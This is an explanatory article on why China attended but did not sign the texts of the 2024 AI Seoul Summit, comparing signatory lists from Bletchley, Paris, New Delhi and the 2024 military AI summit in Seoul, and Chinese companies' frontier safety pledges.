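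In November 2026 a smaller group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They set no common risk limits or deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

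## China's missing signature and who signed at later summits

Seoul is the only one of the first four AI summits that the Chinese government attended without signing anything. China had already agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and it signed the texts of the next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi.

### China's second day at Bletchley

In 2023, it was already unclear how much Britain, the host, wanted China to take part. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" governments that met on the second day at Bletchley Park, and no Chinese delegate appeared in the official handshakes or group photograph. Britain declined to say why. But the day after the summit, China's science ministry said its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, The Japan Times reported.

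Both governments may have been right. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended on both days, but the hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. That meeting was probably the safety testing session. If so, Chinese officials were at Bletchley Park on 2 November but in a different meeting, and the British list includes only those who joined the testing session.

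### Who represented China in Seoul

While the leaders met online on 21 May, Britain's technology department said the Chinese government was taking part in the wider summit (Landi, 2024, *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests*). China joined the ministers' discussions in person the next day, according to the UK government, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*.

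None of them names the Chinese government's representative, so it is unclear whether Beijing sent another vice-minister or someone more junior. The representative's rank need not have kept China from signing, since several countries seem to have signed without sending anyone.

More is known about the Chinese participants from outside government. The UK government lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, spoke in the ministers' session and urged governments to do three things, according to the transcript that Concordia AI published:

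- agree on "red lines", or risks that no country should tolerate
- keep testing models for early warning signs, in all the main countries that develop frontier AI
- decide in advance how to respond when a model crosses a threshold, for instance by requiring more safety research and human oversight until developers have proved it safe.

Tse mentioned a meeting in Beijing at which leading AI scientists had agreed on five red lines, including deception and autonomous replication. The ministers included both in their statement. Tse also told them that at least one government-linked think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks.

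### The claim that China did sign

One account contradicts the official list. Tae Yeon Eom wrote in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese representatives and companies attended the ministers' session and the AI Global Forum, a parallel event the same day, "where they signed ministerial and business statements".

The part about the ministerial statement is wrong. The British and Japanese governments each published a list of signatories, and China is on neither. Same-day news reports also noted that China had joined the talks but had not signed (Landi, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, 2024; MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024).

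Eom also wrote that officials from 28 countries took part in the ministers' discussions, which may help explain the mistake. Anyone who knew that 27 countries had signed and that China had attended could get to 28 by adding China instead of the EU.

The "business statements" could be either of two company pledges. Fourteen companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May, promising among other things to use methods such as watermarking to identify AI-generated content. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024), a Reuters report, names Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and mentions six Korean companies, which leaves five unidentified. One Chinese company signed the other pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May.

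### Zhipu AI and the companies' commitments

That company was Zhipu AI, also written Zhipu.ai. It was the only Chinese developer among the original 16, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. According to the UK government's announcement, they also agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

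Zhipu's signature does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and the pledge is voluntary even for Zhipu. Beijing may still have had a say in the decision to sign. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* says that the Chinese authorities had approved Zhipu's participation, probably as a "trial balloon" to see what would follow if leading Chinese companies signed while the government held back. It does not say how its analysts knew about the approval. The state-owned China Daily reported Zhipu's signature without criticism (Yang (2024), *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*), which suggests at least that Beijing did not mind.

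More companies joined shortly before the Paris summit, and the UK government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that they included two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. In January, the Carnegie Endowment had said that further Chinese signatures could help build an international consensus among companies. It pointed out that a separate set of Chinese AI safety commitments already contained similar promises, such as searching for severe threats by "red-teaming", or attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses.

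The Seoul commitments seem to have had little effect so far. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them when the article appeared, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### Why China did not sign

The Chinese, British and South Korean governments do not seem to have explained why China did not sign. The UK government wrote that it looked forward to "continued engagement with China" but did not comment on the missing signature. Writing in China Daily, Yang named the eleven signatories of the leaders' declaration but did not mention that China had signed neither text.

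The hosts did not invite China to the leaders' session that produced the Seoul Declaration, which is enough to explain why China did not sign it. Analysts at Brookings nevertheless called the reason "not entirely clear" and suggested that China might be reluctant to join arrangements that it sees as promoting a Western-centric view of AI governance.

The suggestion is more plausible for the ministers' statement, which China could presumably have signed. MLex noted that the ministers promised to "focus on actionable items" that would put the themes of the leaders' declaration into practice. By signing, China would have endorsed a programme that eleven other governments had announced without it the day before. This can't be the whole explanation, because India, Indonesia and Kenya were also absent from the leaders' session but signed the ministers' statement.

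The ministers' statement should also have been easier for China to accept than the leaders' text, since it leaves out "democratic values". China probably did not object to the idea of severe risks either, since it had accepted the passage on "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley. Tse's speech shows that a Chinese organisation could argue publicly for red lines, though Tse was not speaking for the government.

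Timing may also explain China's missing signature. The hosts had been slow to tell the European Commission that they wanted documents signed, and a government with a long approval process might have run out of time. But New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, and China does not appear to have joined the Seoul statement since. All of these explanations are conjecture.

### The military summit in Seoul

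South Korea held a separate summit on military AI in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, which is easy to confuse with the AI Seoul Summit. The UK, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya co-hosted it. It was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), after one in The Hague in February 2023. China did not sign the outcome document of the September summit either.

Nearly 100 countries took part, and about 60 of them adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", according to GZERO Media (2024). They agreed that humans should keep control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and that military AI must comply with national and international law. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP's request for comment.

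Fortune ran AFP's report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), which makes China sound unusually defiant. AFP reported only that China did not sign, and some 40 other participating countries did not adopt the blueprint either. The two summits had different subjects and texts, so China's decision in September is not evidence of why it did not sign in May.

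### Paris, February 2025

Of the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 also signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence in Paris. The EU signed both. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. These figures come from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), which includes 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

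A few more governments or organisations probably joined later, since HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories. The additions could include some of the six missing countries, but not the UK or the US, which the same article describes as absent.

China, Brazil and Ireland, the three countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, all signed nine months after Seoul.

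The Paris list is more than twice as long as Seoul's, mostly because more EU member states signed. Only five signed the ministers' statement in their own right, but all 27 signed in Paris. The other 22 make up most of the 37 countries that signed in Paris but not in Seoul. The EU itself had already signed in Seoul, so the list's political reach grew less than its length did. The remaining 15 newcomers included China, Brazil, South Africa, Norway, Thailand and Kazakhstan.

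Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal. A spokesperson for British prime minister Keir Starmer said the UK would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The British government also complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to HCAMag.

The complaint about clarity was fair. On governance, the Paris signatories called for "a global reflection" on subjects from safety to linguistic diversity. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the thresholds for severe risks that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss by then. But Britain had helped to write two earlier sets of texts with few firm obligations, so vagueness alone probably did not deter it.

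China was keen to publicise its signature. Its ambassador to South Korea, Dai Bing, wrote on X that China, Korea, France and more than 60 countries and international organisations had signed together (Kim, *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate*). Korean ministries and companies were restricting the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek at the time over data security concerns. Dai presented China as a partner in the "safe, sustainable" development of AI, and signing alongside Korea helped support that claim.

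### New Delhi, February 2026

Of the 27 Seoul countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye signed the New Delhi declaration, including the two that had refused in Paris. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and IFAD (a UN fund for agricultural development) as signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland signed again.

By 24 February the total had risen to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest to join were Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, so the number of Seoul countries among the signatories stayed the same.

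Twenty of the 27 Seoul countries, and the EU, are on both later lists. The table shows the other seven, along with the three Bletchley countries that did not sign in Seoul.

| Country | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | – | Yes | Yes |
| China | – | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | – | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | – | Yes |
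| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | – |
| Philippines | Yes | – | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | – | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | – | – |
| United Kingdom | Yes | – | Yes |
| United States | Yes | – | Yes |

Türkiye is the only Seoul signatory on neither later list.

The New Delhi signatories include Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the United States. They could all sign partly because the declaration requires so little. In it, they mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of AI testing tools and a set of principles for retraining workers. The declaration refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and to industry-led measures, but it does not use the word "safety" or mention severe risks or thresholds.

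The declaration also omits several subjects that the Paris statement covered, including gender equality, human rights law and the concentration of markets. These omissions may have made it easier for the United States to sign, though this is a guess. Britain's signature is awkward because it had criticized the Paris statement for lacking practical clarity, then a year later signed a text that contains even less about how governments should manage AI together.

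A country's signature in New Delhi is therefore weak evidence that it still supports the plans made in Seoul.

### Smaller groups in 2026

China now also leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on that year's World AI Conference in China, covered WAICO among other subjects. Joining WAICO is a bigger step for a government than signing a summit declaration, so membership would be a clearer sign of support for China's approach than a signature beside China's in Paris or New Delhi.

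Six countries signed the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, far fewer than signed the summit texts. They included France and Canada, which had each signed both the leaders' and the ministers' texts in Seoul. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call.
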